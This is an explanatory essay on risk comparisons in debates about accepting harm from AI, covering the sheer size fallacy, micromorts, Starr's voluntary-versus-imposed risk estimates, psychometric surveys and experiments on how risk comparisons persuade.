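# Voluntary and imposed risk in arguments for accepting harm from AI

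## What does it mean to justify an AI risk by an everyday one?

A risk comparison describes the size of one risk relative to another, for example by stating that a mile of driving is more likely to kill a traveller than a mile of flying. Officials and journalists use such comparisons to explain unfamiliar dangers. People also use them to argue about how much danger from artificial intelligence (AI) the public should accept. A self-driving car may hit a cyclist, or a software assistant may send its user's private files to a stranger. Some researchers also fear that a future system far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Those who defend taking such risks often point out that driving and surgery kill people, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them. Critics usually answer that drivers and patients chose their risk, while nobody asked the people whom AI endangers.

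The defence has a simple form:

1. People accept risk A.
2. AI risk B is no larger than A.
3. So people should accept B.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called this inference the "sheer size fallacy" and listed it first among the ten errors in public debate that he described in *Fallacies of risk* (2004). In one example, from the excerpts that Curry reprinted in *Fallacies of risk* (2013), a speaker tells people to put up with a chemical because lightning is a bigger danger to them. The inference is also common outside technology. Lawfare, a site on national security law, discussed the remark that Americans should worry less about terrorism because people also die slipping in the bath, an argument that the journalist Justin Fox had labelled "the Bathtub Fallacy". The conclusion that B is acceptable may still be true, but steps 1 and 2 do not establish it without further premises.

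In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most kinds of mental work. A driver may run somebody over on the way to work, and a person who stops to chat may pass on the flu, so Decker concludes that raising other people's risk of death cannot be wrong in itself. Anyone who opposes AGI on that principle is then open to a charge of hypocrisy. Decker adds that people risk death every day for pleasures much smaller than the immortality AGI might bring.

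Decker never asserts step 2, however. Decker argues that people should accept even "a substantial risk of human extinction", which is far greater than the risk of driving to work. If the driving example succeeds, it refutes an absolute rule against endangering others, but it doesn't establish how much danger is permissible, so a reader can accept the example and still reject AGI. Decker addresses the amount of danger separately, by citing the size of the benefit and the view that extinction only rearranges deaths that were coming anyway.

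### The hidden premises

Step 3 follows only if people accept A for its size alone, if the speaker measured A and B the same way, and if the people who bear each risk are also the people who benefit from it.

People rarely accept a risk just because it is small. Hansson argues, in the passages that Curry reprinted, that they accept a package made up of the risk, its benefits and whatever else bears on the decision. A patient agrees to an anaesthetic in order to have an operation, and would refuse the same anaesthetic without one. People have never been able to refuse some other risks, such as lightning.

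What people accept can also differ from what they ought to accept. A risk is acceptable if it is reasonable to permit, given its benefits, its alternatives and who bears it. Operating on a dying patient can be acceptable even when the risk is large, while a very small risk can be unacceptable if a safer option costs the same. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, retells a thought experiment that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to put to first-year law students. An evil deity offers a gift that would make life more pleasant, in exchange for the lives of 1,000 young people a year, chosen by lot. Almost every student turned it down. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which was killing some 55,000 Americans a year when he wrote the story down in 1985. A student who finds no difference has to change one of the two judgements,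 but could consistently either accept the gift or conclude that the country should never have tolerated so many road deaths. Anyone who justifies the risks of AI by comparing them to those of cars therefore assumes that it was reasonable to accept the risks of cars.

The second premise, that A and B share a measure, depends on what "risk" means. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists five common meanings, two of which matter for claims about size. Risk can mean the probability of an unwanted event, or that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be. Measured by probability, a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that kills one person is a hundred times as large a risk as a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50. Measured by expected deaths, it is only twice as large (0.1 against 0.05).

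A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, a convenient unit for deadly risks. The electrical engineer Ronald Howard coined it in 1980, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*, which puts a marathon at seven micromorts. The mathematics magazine Plus gives ten for a general anaesthetic, excluding the operation itself. For driving, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimated 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. That is one death per 98 million miles, so a vehicle generates one micromort about every 98 miles. An anaesthetic therefore corresponds to about 980 miles on the road.

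The 98 miles do not measure the driver's own danger, because NHTSA's count of deaths includes people outside the vehicle, as its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) explains. In 2024, by Wittasek's figures, 7,080 of the 39,254 people who died on US roads, or 18%, were on foot. Comparisons also go wrong when the assumed exposure is not stated. *Improving Risk Communication*, a report for the US National Research Council by the Committee on Risk Perception and Communication, quotes a 1988 statement that living for 20 years with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, can be at least as deadly as the 2% risk of dying in a car accident. The committee objected that the statement does not specify the level of exposure to each risk and ignores harms short of death.

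The most serious AI risks are even harder to put on this scale. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, has personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade, as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Ten percent is 100,000 micromorts for each person. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 27 a day, equivalent to driving roughly 2,700 miles in America every day. But the driving figure is based on NHTSA's crash records, while Hubinger's is one expert's judgement about something that has never happened. Micromorts also measure each person's chance of death separately, so they don't distinguish between many separate deaths and everyone dying at once.

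The period over which a risk is counted also matters. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against judging each new model on its own, because the risk accumulates across releases and companies. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 50% by the 35th release.

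### Who bears the risk and who benefits

The remaining premise concerns the people affected, and the size of a risk doesn't show who they are. Hansson's example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* is a polluting factory in Sweden. The economic gain to the country outweighs the total harm to health, but the neighbours bear all the harm and receive a much smaller share of the gain. Adding up all the risks and benefits hides this, so the distribution of risk, meaning who bears a risk compared with who gets the benefit, has to be considered separately.

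In an earlier talk, *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) traced many public disputes over technology to the difference between "risk" as a noun and "to risk" as a verb. Experts tend to discuss the size of a risk, while members of the public often object to the act of someone risking their lives. In Hansson's view, anyone who exposes a particular person to a risk must give reasons why that person may be exposed, and showing that the risk is acceptable in the abstract is not enough.

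A risk is voluntary if the person facing it knows of it and could avoid it without giving up too much, so voluntariness is a matter of degree. A risk is imposed if someone's action creates it for others who did not agree to it. Controllability is different from both, and means how far people can reduce a risk by their own actions once they face it. For example, an airline passenger takes a voluntary risk but has almost no control over it after take-off, while a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk from traffic can still reduce it by looking before crossing.

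With AI, the people at risk fall into three groups.

- **Users** choose to run the system. They include the passenger who orders a self-driving taxi and the office worker who lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, handle her email. They get the benefit directly and can usually stop.
- **Bystanders** face the system's risks without using it, like the cyclist beside the taxi or the client whose confidential messages sit in the office worker's inbox. The cyclist can at least keep a distance. The client may not know that the agent exists.
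- **Everyone alive** is exposed if an AI system could cause a global catastrophe. Giving up AI products does not take a person out of this group, and the developers belong to it too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after earlier work at OpenAI, had this exposure in view when he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", in words that Franzen quotes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has likened it to Russian roulette, as Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026).

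An everyday comparison may suit one group and fail for another. Surgery resembles the user's position, since the patient bears the danger, hopes for the cure and signs the consent form, but it has little in common with the position of the client whose messages leak. When the risk falls on everyone alive, even a correct comparison can mislead. Häggström considers a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. For each person that is a single micromort, about the risk a car generates in 98 miles, but for the company that releases the model it is an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. Häggström thinks that figure deserves very serious weight, though he does not treat it as decisive because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a disputed method.

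The reply that nobody gave permission is an objection to this third premise. Häggström illustrates it with a story about a taxi. The car reaches a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks the family in the back whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills them all. They decline. Häggström writes that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few or none of his eight billion fellow humans before the release of GPT-5, then the company's next model. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint about AI products in general, saying they are released "without our permission or consent".

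Taken literally, the reply would require every person's agreement, which is too much. Any one person could then veto any project that affects many people, and Häggström accepts that this would halt technological progress. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Decker's driving example is therefore a good answer to someone who claims a personal veto, but it does not answer the demand for a public decision, since legislatures set most of the rules people drive under.

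### Conveying size and establishing acceptability

Someone can compare an AI risk with driving simply to convey its size, without offering the three-step argument. Few people have a feel for a probability of 0.00001, and it helps to say that this is about the risk of one general anaesthetic. The Committee on Risk Perception and Communication concluded that comparisons can make unfamiliar magnitudes easier to grasp, but that "risk comparison alone cannot establish levels of acceptable risk". It said that other factors also matter, including whether exposure is voluntary and how much people dread the outcome.

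The same limit applies to everyday comparisons used to condemn AI. *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) turns a Nobel laureate's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity into a decision about boarding a plane. The comparison conveys 10% very well, but as an argument it needs further premises, just as the defence of AI does. A traveller who doesn't board loses a trip and can take another plane, whereas people dispute what would be lost by forgoing advanced AI. Hansson's list also includes this reversed inference, under the name "converse sheer size fallacy".

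A comparison can show that a risk is acceptable only if it is between options in the same decision. Hansson's example, also from the passages that Curry reprinted, is a pesticide, which a regulator should compare with the other pesticides or non-chemical methods that could replace it. A developer with a new AI model can release it now, release it later with more safeguards, restrict it to a few customers or keep it in the laboratory. The developer should compare the risks and benefits of those options. The death rate on the roads is irrelevant to the choice because it is the same under every option, unless the model is used to drive cars.

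## Do people accept larger risks when they choose them?

Critics who reply that drivers and patients chose their risk rely on a difference that most people seem to care about. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones. Re-analysis did not support that figure. Psychologists who then asked people directly found that they also tend to see voluntary risks as familiar and controllable, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from choice.

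### Starr's factor of 1,000

Starr inferred what people accept from accident records and economic data rather than by asking them, an approach known as revealed preference. This approach needs two assumptions, which Otway and Cohen (1975) quote in *Revealed Preferences*: the records must show consistent patterns of death from technology in public use, and the preferences behind those patterns must last long enough to predict later decisions. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr also assumed that society had found, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity.

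Starr estimated the death rate per hour of exposure and the dollar benefit per person for several common activities. On a graph of risk against benefit, the activities fell into two bands, one for voluntary activities, such as skiing, and one for involuntary ones. Within each band, the tolerated risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much to people carried about eight times the risk. For the same benefit, the risk was about 1,000 times higher in the voluntary band than in the involuntary one.

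The gap looks wider when risk is measured per hour than per year. Suppose a woman skis for 50 hours a year and lives beside a power line for all 8,760 hours, and an hour of skiing is 1,000 times as deadly as an hour near the line. Her yearly risk from skiing is then only about six times her risk from the power line.

Starr based the involuntary band on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. This means he counted road travel as involuntary, although it is now the standard example of a freely chosen risk. His classification is defensible, since few Americans could avoid traffic. But his figure cannot support the argument that AI should be 1,000 times safer than driving because people choose to drive.

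### What the re-analysis left standing

Otway and Cohen, working for a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency, used Starr's method to refit curves to his data. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, instead of Starr's 3. They left natural hazards out of the involuntary group because Starr had given them no benefit and had placed them arbitrarily along the benefit axis. In the curve fitted to the other three points, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit.

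Curves with such different slopes cannot stay a constant distance apart. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk shrinks by a factor of about 18 each time the benefit doubles, so a ratio of 1,000 falls to 1 once the benefit has grown about fivefold. The two fitted curves do cross. Otway and Cohen concluded that any numerical relationship between the two kinds of risk "would seem speculative". They did not offer their own exponents as a replacement for Starr's cube rule, because they had fitted the curves only to test that rule impartially, and with so few points, moving one changes the whole curve.

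The position of each point was uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much national output would fall without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industry came to only about $100 per person, though they did not claim that either figure was right. Under Starr's cube rule, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in acceptable risk, so the choice of method alone could make electricity look like a voluntary activity.

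Starr had also supported the cube rule with data on miners, whose pay rose with the accident rate. Otway and Cohen replied that most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work. After they subtracted a basic $2.00 an hour, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more and have fewer accidents than smaller ones, which is hard to explain if wages mainly compensate for danger.

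They were equally doubtful about a third idea of Starr's, that the death rate from disease serves as a psychological yardstick for other risks. Starr had pointed out that car travel spread as it became safer, until almost everyone took part and the risk settled near that of disease. But while participation rose about sevenfold, disposable income rose about fourfold after inflation, so more people may have driven simply because they could afford a car.

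Otway and Cohen still thought, without giving a number, that personal control and the possibility of avoiding exposure appear to play an important part in whether people accept a risk, and that people do weigh an activity's benefits against its drawbacks. They also credited Starr with stating caveats that later readers dropped. Their deeper objection was to the method itself. Accident records give the actual size of a risk, but people respond to the size they believe it has, often on poor information. People also take some risks for reasons, such as prestige, that accident records don't show.

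### Thirty activities and nine scales

Researchers can ask people what they think about a risk when records don't show it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, to judge thirty activities and technologies, including skiing, surgery, motor vehicles and nuclear power. Researchers call this approach psychometric because it turns attitudes into numbers.

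The survey had three stages. Some participants ranked the thirty items by their risk of death and others by their benefit to society, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the rest relative to it. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Finally, everyone rated each item on nine seven-point scales:

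- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far personal skill or care can prevent death
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people have learned to live with it or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Knowledge has a scale of its own here, so the first scale captures only a part of what makes a risk voluntary.

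The answers contradicted Starr's premise that society had already struck the right balance between risk and benefit. Participants found the present risk acceptable in only about 40% of their judgements and too high in about half. But Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk for greater benefits found some support. After the researchers adjusted each risk to the level that participants said they would accept, more beneficial activities tended to have higher acceptable risks. The correlations were modest, at 0.42 among those who had judged risk first and 0.31 among those who had judged benefit first (1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 none).

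The nine ratings were strongly correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce the correlations among many measurements. Two factors accounted for most of the correlations. Later papers call them unknown risk, for dangers that seem new, delayed and poorly understood, and dread risk, for dangers that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening.

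Nuclear power was the most extreme case in *Rating the Risks*. Students, League members and members of a business club called the Active Club all rated it at or near the undesirable end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, yet the same groups judged them more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded than nuclear power. Experts' estimates of risk closely followed the number of deaths a year and were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

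### Does voluntariness have an effect of its own?

In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic and colleagues dispute Starr's view that voluntariness is the main thing that makes a risk tolerable. Familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also seem to influence what people accept, and hazards that people rate as voluntary also tend to get high ratings for control and knowledge. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog's summary of a 1980 chapter by the same psychologists, describes a sharper version of the argument. The argument was that the involuntary hazards in their research tended to be the ones that could kill many people at once, so the public might demand strict standards because of the potential for catastrophe rather than because the risks are involuntary.

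Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) replicated the 1978 survey in *What makes risk acceptable*. In August 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and dropped eight who failed checks that they were reading the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged risk first and 42 judged benefit first. They rated the same thirty activities on the same nine scales as in the original survey.

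The activities ranked in much the same order as they had 35 years earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation among the nine characteristics, 84% compared with 80% in 1978. A factor loading measures how closely a characteristic follows a factor, on a scale from −1 to 1. Involuntariness had loadings of 0.89 on the unknown factor and 0.03 on the dread factor in 1978, but 0.64 and 0.65 in 2013, so an involuntary risk now tended to be dreaded as well as unfamiliar. Lack of control had also become more closely associated with dread.

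The squares of the two loadings for 2013 add up to 0.83, so the two factors accounted for 83% of the variation in the voluntariness ratings. Only the remaining 17% could be specific to voluntariness, compared with 21% in 1978. Researchers can therefore learn little about the effect of choice by itself from a survey of thirty familiar activities.

Fox-Glassman and Weber estimated the independent effect of voluntariness using a regression that holds the other eight characteristics constant. Each step towards the involuntary end of the seven-point scale went with 10.2 more points of perceived risk, when the average activity scored about 35. This is evidence for an independent effect, but the estimate is fragile because it rests on thirty averages and nine overlapping predictors, with a correlation of 0.80 between voluntariness and control. In the same regression, each step towards greater control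 went with 14.7 more points of perceived risk, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Coefficients often take surprising signs when predictors overlap this much. Fox-Glassman and Weber's own explanation is that the activities with the highest scores, such as smoking, police work and keeping a handgun, are mostly ones that people take on knowingly.

Feeling that something is risky is also different from refusing to accept it. The two factors explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk but only 21% of the variation in the level of risk participants would accept. The link found in 1978 between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Both correlations were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

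Looking at particular activities helps to separate the characteristics. The table gives average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey. Its last column shows the factor by which participants wanted the risk reduced, first for those who had judged risk and then for those who had judged benefit. A number below 1 means they would have tolerated more risk.

| Activity | Involuntary (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) | Catastrophic (1–7) | Dreaded (1–7) | Should be safer by a factor of |
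|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.57 | 5.08 | 2.50 | 2.24 | 12.1 / 7.1 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.88 | 2.68 | 6.00 | 4.49 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.04 | 4.41 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 7.9 / 4.7 |
| Surgery | 3.99 | 2.71 | 2.28 | 4.58 | 3.4 / 2.6 |
| Electric power | 4.24 | 4.08 | 3.65 | 2.56 | 1.1 / 1.2 |
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 2.19 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 2.5 / 2.7 |

Participants did not see driving or surgery, the standard comparisons for AI, as clearly voluntary. They rated motor vehicles as slightly more involuntary than the average activity and surgery as almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. They also wanted road travel to be five to eight times safer, so arguments that assume people accept the risk of driving are wrong about these participants.

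People's tolerance of a risk also doesn't depend simply on whether they chose it. Skiing was the most voluntary of the thirty activities, yet participants wanted its risk cut more than nuclear power's. Electric power was about as involuntary as surgery but much less dreaded, and participants were nearly content with its risk. They would have let commercial aviation become more dangerous, even though it could be catastrophic and gave people little control. The extreme figures should be treated with caution. Participants left the risk as it was in two-thirds of all judgements, so the average of 12 for skiing probably reflects a few people who typed in very large numbers.

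Involuntary risks may also come with larger benefits. In the 2013 data, each step towards involuntary was associated with 15.6 more points of benefit to society, on a scale where the highest average was 86. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that the more useful a risky technology is, the more likely a society is to impose it on its members, as with electricity and vaccination. Starr tried to allow for this by comparing activities with equal benefits, but his comparison was only as accurate as his measurements of those benefits.

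### Choices about deaths prevented

Ratings don't specify the number of deaths, so each participant may imagine a different one. Researchers can instead state the numbers and ask people which deaths they would prevent. Someone who would rather save 100 people from an imposed hazard than 120 from a voluntary one counts each imposed death as at least 20% worse. The researcher must still keep other things equal, because mountaineers and the neighbours of a chemical plant differ in how far they consented, but also in who profits from the danger and whom the public would blame for a death.

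Researchers have used similar choices to test whether people dislike large accidents more than small ones when the expected number of deaths is the same, a dislike that might explain the apparent effect of voluntariness. For example, one policy may cause ten separate deaths for certain, while another carries a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Both have an expected toll of ten, but a person who is averse to catastrophe prefers the first. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies from psychology, decision science and behavioural economics, and found more evidence against this preference than for it.

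Their conclusion makes it harder to explain the public's strictness about involuntary hazards by catastrophe alone. It is still compatible with the strong reaction to nuclear power, because people did not expect nuclear power to have the same death toll as other technologies. When asked to imagine a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over 25% expected at least 100,000 deaths. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. People who believe the higher figures can oppose nuclear power simply because they expect it to kill more people.

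Some analysts had proposed giving catastrophes extra weight in safety decisions by counting an accident with N deaths as N raised to some power above 1. With a power of 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people would count as much as 1,000 separate deaths. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such formula could work. They argued that an accident also matters for what it reveals about future risk. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately, yet it changed the future of the nuclear industry. A single crash by a self-driving car could have a similar effect if it exposed a fault in software that thousands of other cars were running.

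### What surveys about AI have measured

The psychometric studies imply that people should strongly resist AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) describes AI as a typical example of a risk that is new and that people feel little control over, whereas traffic hazards are familiar but vary in how much dread they cause. The study uses a large national probability sample to sort US adults into groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits, then compares the groups' attitudes to driving safety. It assumes that people who find one technology threatening tend to find others threatening too. If that is right, comparing AI with driving will do least to reassure the people who worry most about AI, since many of them will also worry about traffic.

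That study describes AI as new and uncontrollable as part of its theory. To find out whether these qualities make people reject AI, a survey has to measure them separately and compare them with acceptance. Recent research has mostly addressed other questions.

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), respondents in two survey waves rated the use of AI in seven decisions, including diagnosing an illness, hiring, granting a loan and releasing a prisoner, on a scale from 1 ("not acceptable at all") to 5 ("definitely acceptable"). In the second wave, people with a general education rated AI about half a point lower than the baseline education group for loans, medical diagnosis and insurance premiums, but hardly differed from it on ending a patient's therapy or releasing prisoners. A prisoner or a job applicant has little say in whether the decision-maker uses AI, so these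 scenarios come close to imposed risk. But the comparisons by education, language region and gender cannot show whether the lack of choice lowers acceptance.

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the difference between users and bystanders. Kieslich and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 488 people in Germany about two tasks: legal consultation, in which a person asks a chatbot about her own case, and legal mediation, in which an AI tool replaces a judge in processing both sides' documents and proposing a settlement. They point out that consultation also affects the other party to a dispute, who has to respond to a case prepared with AI even if he never used the chatbot himself, although consultation looks like the more voluntary task.

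To explain who accepts the risk, Kieslich and colleagues tested people's knowledge and use of AI, their experience of discrimination, their politics and demographic background, and how fair they thought AI and the legal system were. They did not include voluntariness or dread. They also criticise most earlier surveys for asking how risky an application seems without finding out why. One study they review measured the perceived risks and benefits of 71 AI tasks in Germany. Respondents considered deciding legal cases very risky and of only limited benefit to society. These ratings could reflect a fear of errors, a dislike of having no choice or a belief that judges need empathy.

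The claim that people resist AI because companies impose it on them is plausible on this evidence, but it is extrapolated from research on nuclear power, pesticides and other older technologies. The surveys do show that people's acceptance of AI depends on what it is used for. A researcher could test the claim by describing the same AI tool, with the same error rate, to two groups, telling one group that the people affected can refuse it and the other that they cannot.

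### From what people accept to what they should accept

Even a precise, well-replicated ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk could not set policy by itself, because the risks people have accepted may not have been reasonable, as with cars. Starr tried to rule this out by assuming an "essentially optimum" balance between risk and benefit, but the people psychologists later questioned mostly rejected that assumption. Slovic and colleagues took their answers as a sign that people were dissatisfied with how markets and regulators had balanced the two. A high death rate can persist because people have no other road to work, or because those in danger lack the money or votes to change it.

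Using surveys instead of accident records avoids this difficulty but creates others. Respondents may be wrong about the facts, as they perhaps were about the death toll of a nuclear disaster. Average scores also don't show how risk is distributed, like the totals in Hansson's factory example, and they don't justify exposing any particular person to it.

Slovic and colleagues report a more political objection from Otway, who, in a 1982 article with Thomas, saw risk-perception research as a tool in a dispute that was really about the legitimacy of institutions and the fair distribution of hazards and benefits. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot settle every question. This is reasonable, since a regulator who knows that people dread a technology can expect opposition and look for its causes. But that knowledge does not show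 whether the opposition is justified, and some scholars, including the law professor Cass Sunstein, doubt that the public's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk deserves much weight.

The nine characteristics are not all equally important morally. Dread is a reaction, and it can fade through habit while the danger stays the same. Whether people could have refused a risk, and whether they can protect themselves from it, are facts about their situation. Suppose a company tests an unreliable self-driving car on a residential street without telling anyone. A pedestrian who does not know the car is there feels no dread, and might call her street perfectly safe in a survey, even though she has had no chance to avoid the risk.

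## What can a comparison between two risks show?

Chemical companies compared their risks with everyday ones long before AI companies existed, and people who lived near their plants often resented it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, commissioned a manual to help plant managers make better comparisons. *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) sorts comparisons into five ranks by how much each is likely to strain the neighbours' trust. The manual's examples are about air pollution, so the table gives an AI example for each rank.

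| Rank | Comparison | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, a risk with an official standard, or different estimates of one risk | This agent leaks private files half as often as last year's version. |
| 2 | Acting with not acting, alternative solutions to one problem, or the same risk in other places | Releasing the model now is riskier than releasing it after another month of tests. |
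| 3 | An average risk with its peak, or one source of a harm with all sources of it | The agent causes 1% of the firm's data leaks. |
| 4 | A risk with its costs or benefits, or with another specific cause of the same harm | The agent exposes fewer customers than stolen passwords do. |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | The agent is less likely to harm you than your drive to work. |

Covello and colleagues' standard example of a fifth-rank comparison is a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant is less dangerous than driving to the meeting or smoking a cigarette during the break. They expected listeners to hear two claims in this, that the plant's risk must be more acceptable because it is smaller and that people who drive or smoke "have surrendered their right to object". They called this a false argument. The second claim is much the same as the charge of hypocrisy that Decker's driving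 example invites against opponents of AGI.

The ranks predict how people will react to a comparison, not whether it is good evidence. The second rank includes comparisons between options in one decision, which Hansson thinks can bear on acceptability. Benefits are also relevant to acceptability, but comparisons of risk with benefit are only in the fourth rank, because neighbours may take talk of tax revenue as a bribe and talk of lost jobs as blackmail.

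### Testing the ranking

Covello and colleagues based the ranking on experience rather than experiments. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* by asking four diverse groups to judge 14 example statements from the manual. Covello and colleagues had written the statements for the manager of an imaginary small-town plant that made ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise instruments and that may cause cancer. Roth and colleagues found no correlation between the groups' judgements and the manual's ranking. The groups judged comparisons of unrelated risks relatively favourably.

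The statement's modest wording may explain its appeal. The manager admitted to comparing apples and oranges, and said the purpose was "only to put the size of the risk in context". Roth and colleagues suggested that people may have liked the statement because it did not argue that the risk was acceptable. In *What Should We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) called this "a critical point". They also noted that participants had judged the statements as if advising a manager in a calm town, and they expected such comparisons to do worse where people were angry.

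Later experiments supported neither explanation. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, gave the same statements to more than 200 New Jersey residents and added a scenario with an unfamiliar manager and an angry town. The manual's ranking failed in both scenarios, and individuals' preferences differed too much for any single ranking to fit them all. Johnson (2004), in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, then added the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you" to the comparisons. This did not lower the 303 participants' ratings of the comparisons, and those who never saw the sentence were just as likely to think that the manager was trying to persuade them to accept the risk.

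The factory was hypothetical, so none of these people lived near it, and real neighbours might be less forgiving. Still, the results count against the common belief that everyday comparisons always offend. Fischhoff, one of Roth's co-authors, nevertheless wrote in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995) that such comparisons are "as unpopular in practice as they are disingenuous in principle". He cited only the anecdotal experience of risk communicators as evidence that the comparisons are unpopular. His objection in principle is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how listeners react. He thought it legitimate to want consistent choices but, like Hansson, held that "risk decisions are not about risks alone".

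### The asbestos jury

Slovic, Kraus and Covello also tested the effect of using a comparison to argue that a risk is acceptable. They recruited 117 people through a community newspaper advertisement to act as jurors in a simulated trial. In the fictional case, Jefferson Junior High School accused its asbestos insulation supplier of exposing students and staff to an unreasonable risk of disease. All the jurors read that the school's air contained an average of 0.001 asbestos fibres per cubic centimetre. Three years there would raise a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million, or about a quarter of a micromort.

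One group of 30 received no further information. A second group of 27 also saw a table of everyday risks, in deaths per million people:

- smoking a pack of cigarettes a day for 20 years: 88,000
- drinking a diet soft drink with saccharin every day for a lifetime: 170
- chest X-rays: 41
- eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day: 11
- living in a brick house: 4
- attending the school for three years: 0.23

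A fictional defence expert, Dr Davis, explained the table and said he would not worry if members of his family attended the school.

The remaining 60 jurors saw all this and then read a reply from Dr Stewart, an expert for the school. Stewart objected that asbestos levels might be much higher than the average, for example during repairs. He also argued that accepting one risk does not commit anyone to accepting a smaller one, and that even a tiny risk is unacceptable if it brings no benefit or if a safer alternative would do the same job. He pointed out that most of the risks in the table were voluntary, whereas the children had no control over the asbestos. Stewart conceded that the risk might be very low.

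| Information | Average risk rating (1–7) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos risk alone | 3.53 | 54% |
| With the comparison | 2.48 | 30% |
| With the comparison and the critique | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparison substantially reduced both the risk rating and the share of guilty verdicts, and the critique cancelled almost all of the effect. The first group saw the table after giving their verdicts, and it changed how large they thought the risk was much more than it changed their view of the company. Of the 30 jurors in that group, 21 lowered their rating of the risk and none raised it, but only two switched from guilty to not guilty.

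Slovic and colleagues advised caution because the trial was artificial and the arguments were short. Davis also vouched for the school's safety when he explained the numbers, so his reassurance may have contributed to the drop to 30%. Stewart made several objections at once, so we can't tell whether the jurors cared about voluntariness, the missing benefit or the peaks during repairs. The risk rating also recovered, which is odd because Stewart accepted that the risk could be very low. The jurors may have believed his point about peaks, or used "high risk" to mean that the company should not have exposed the children at all.

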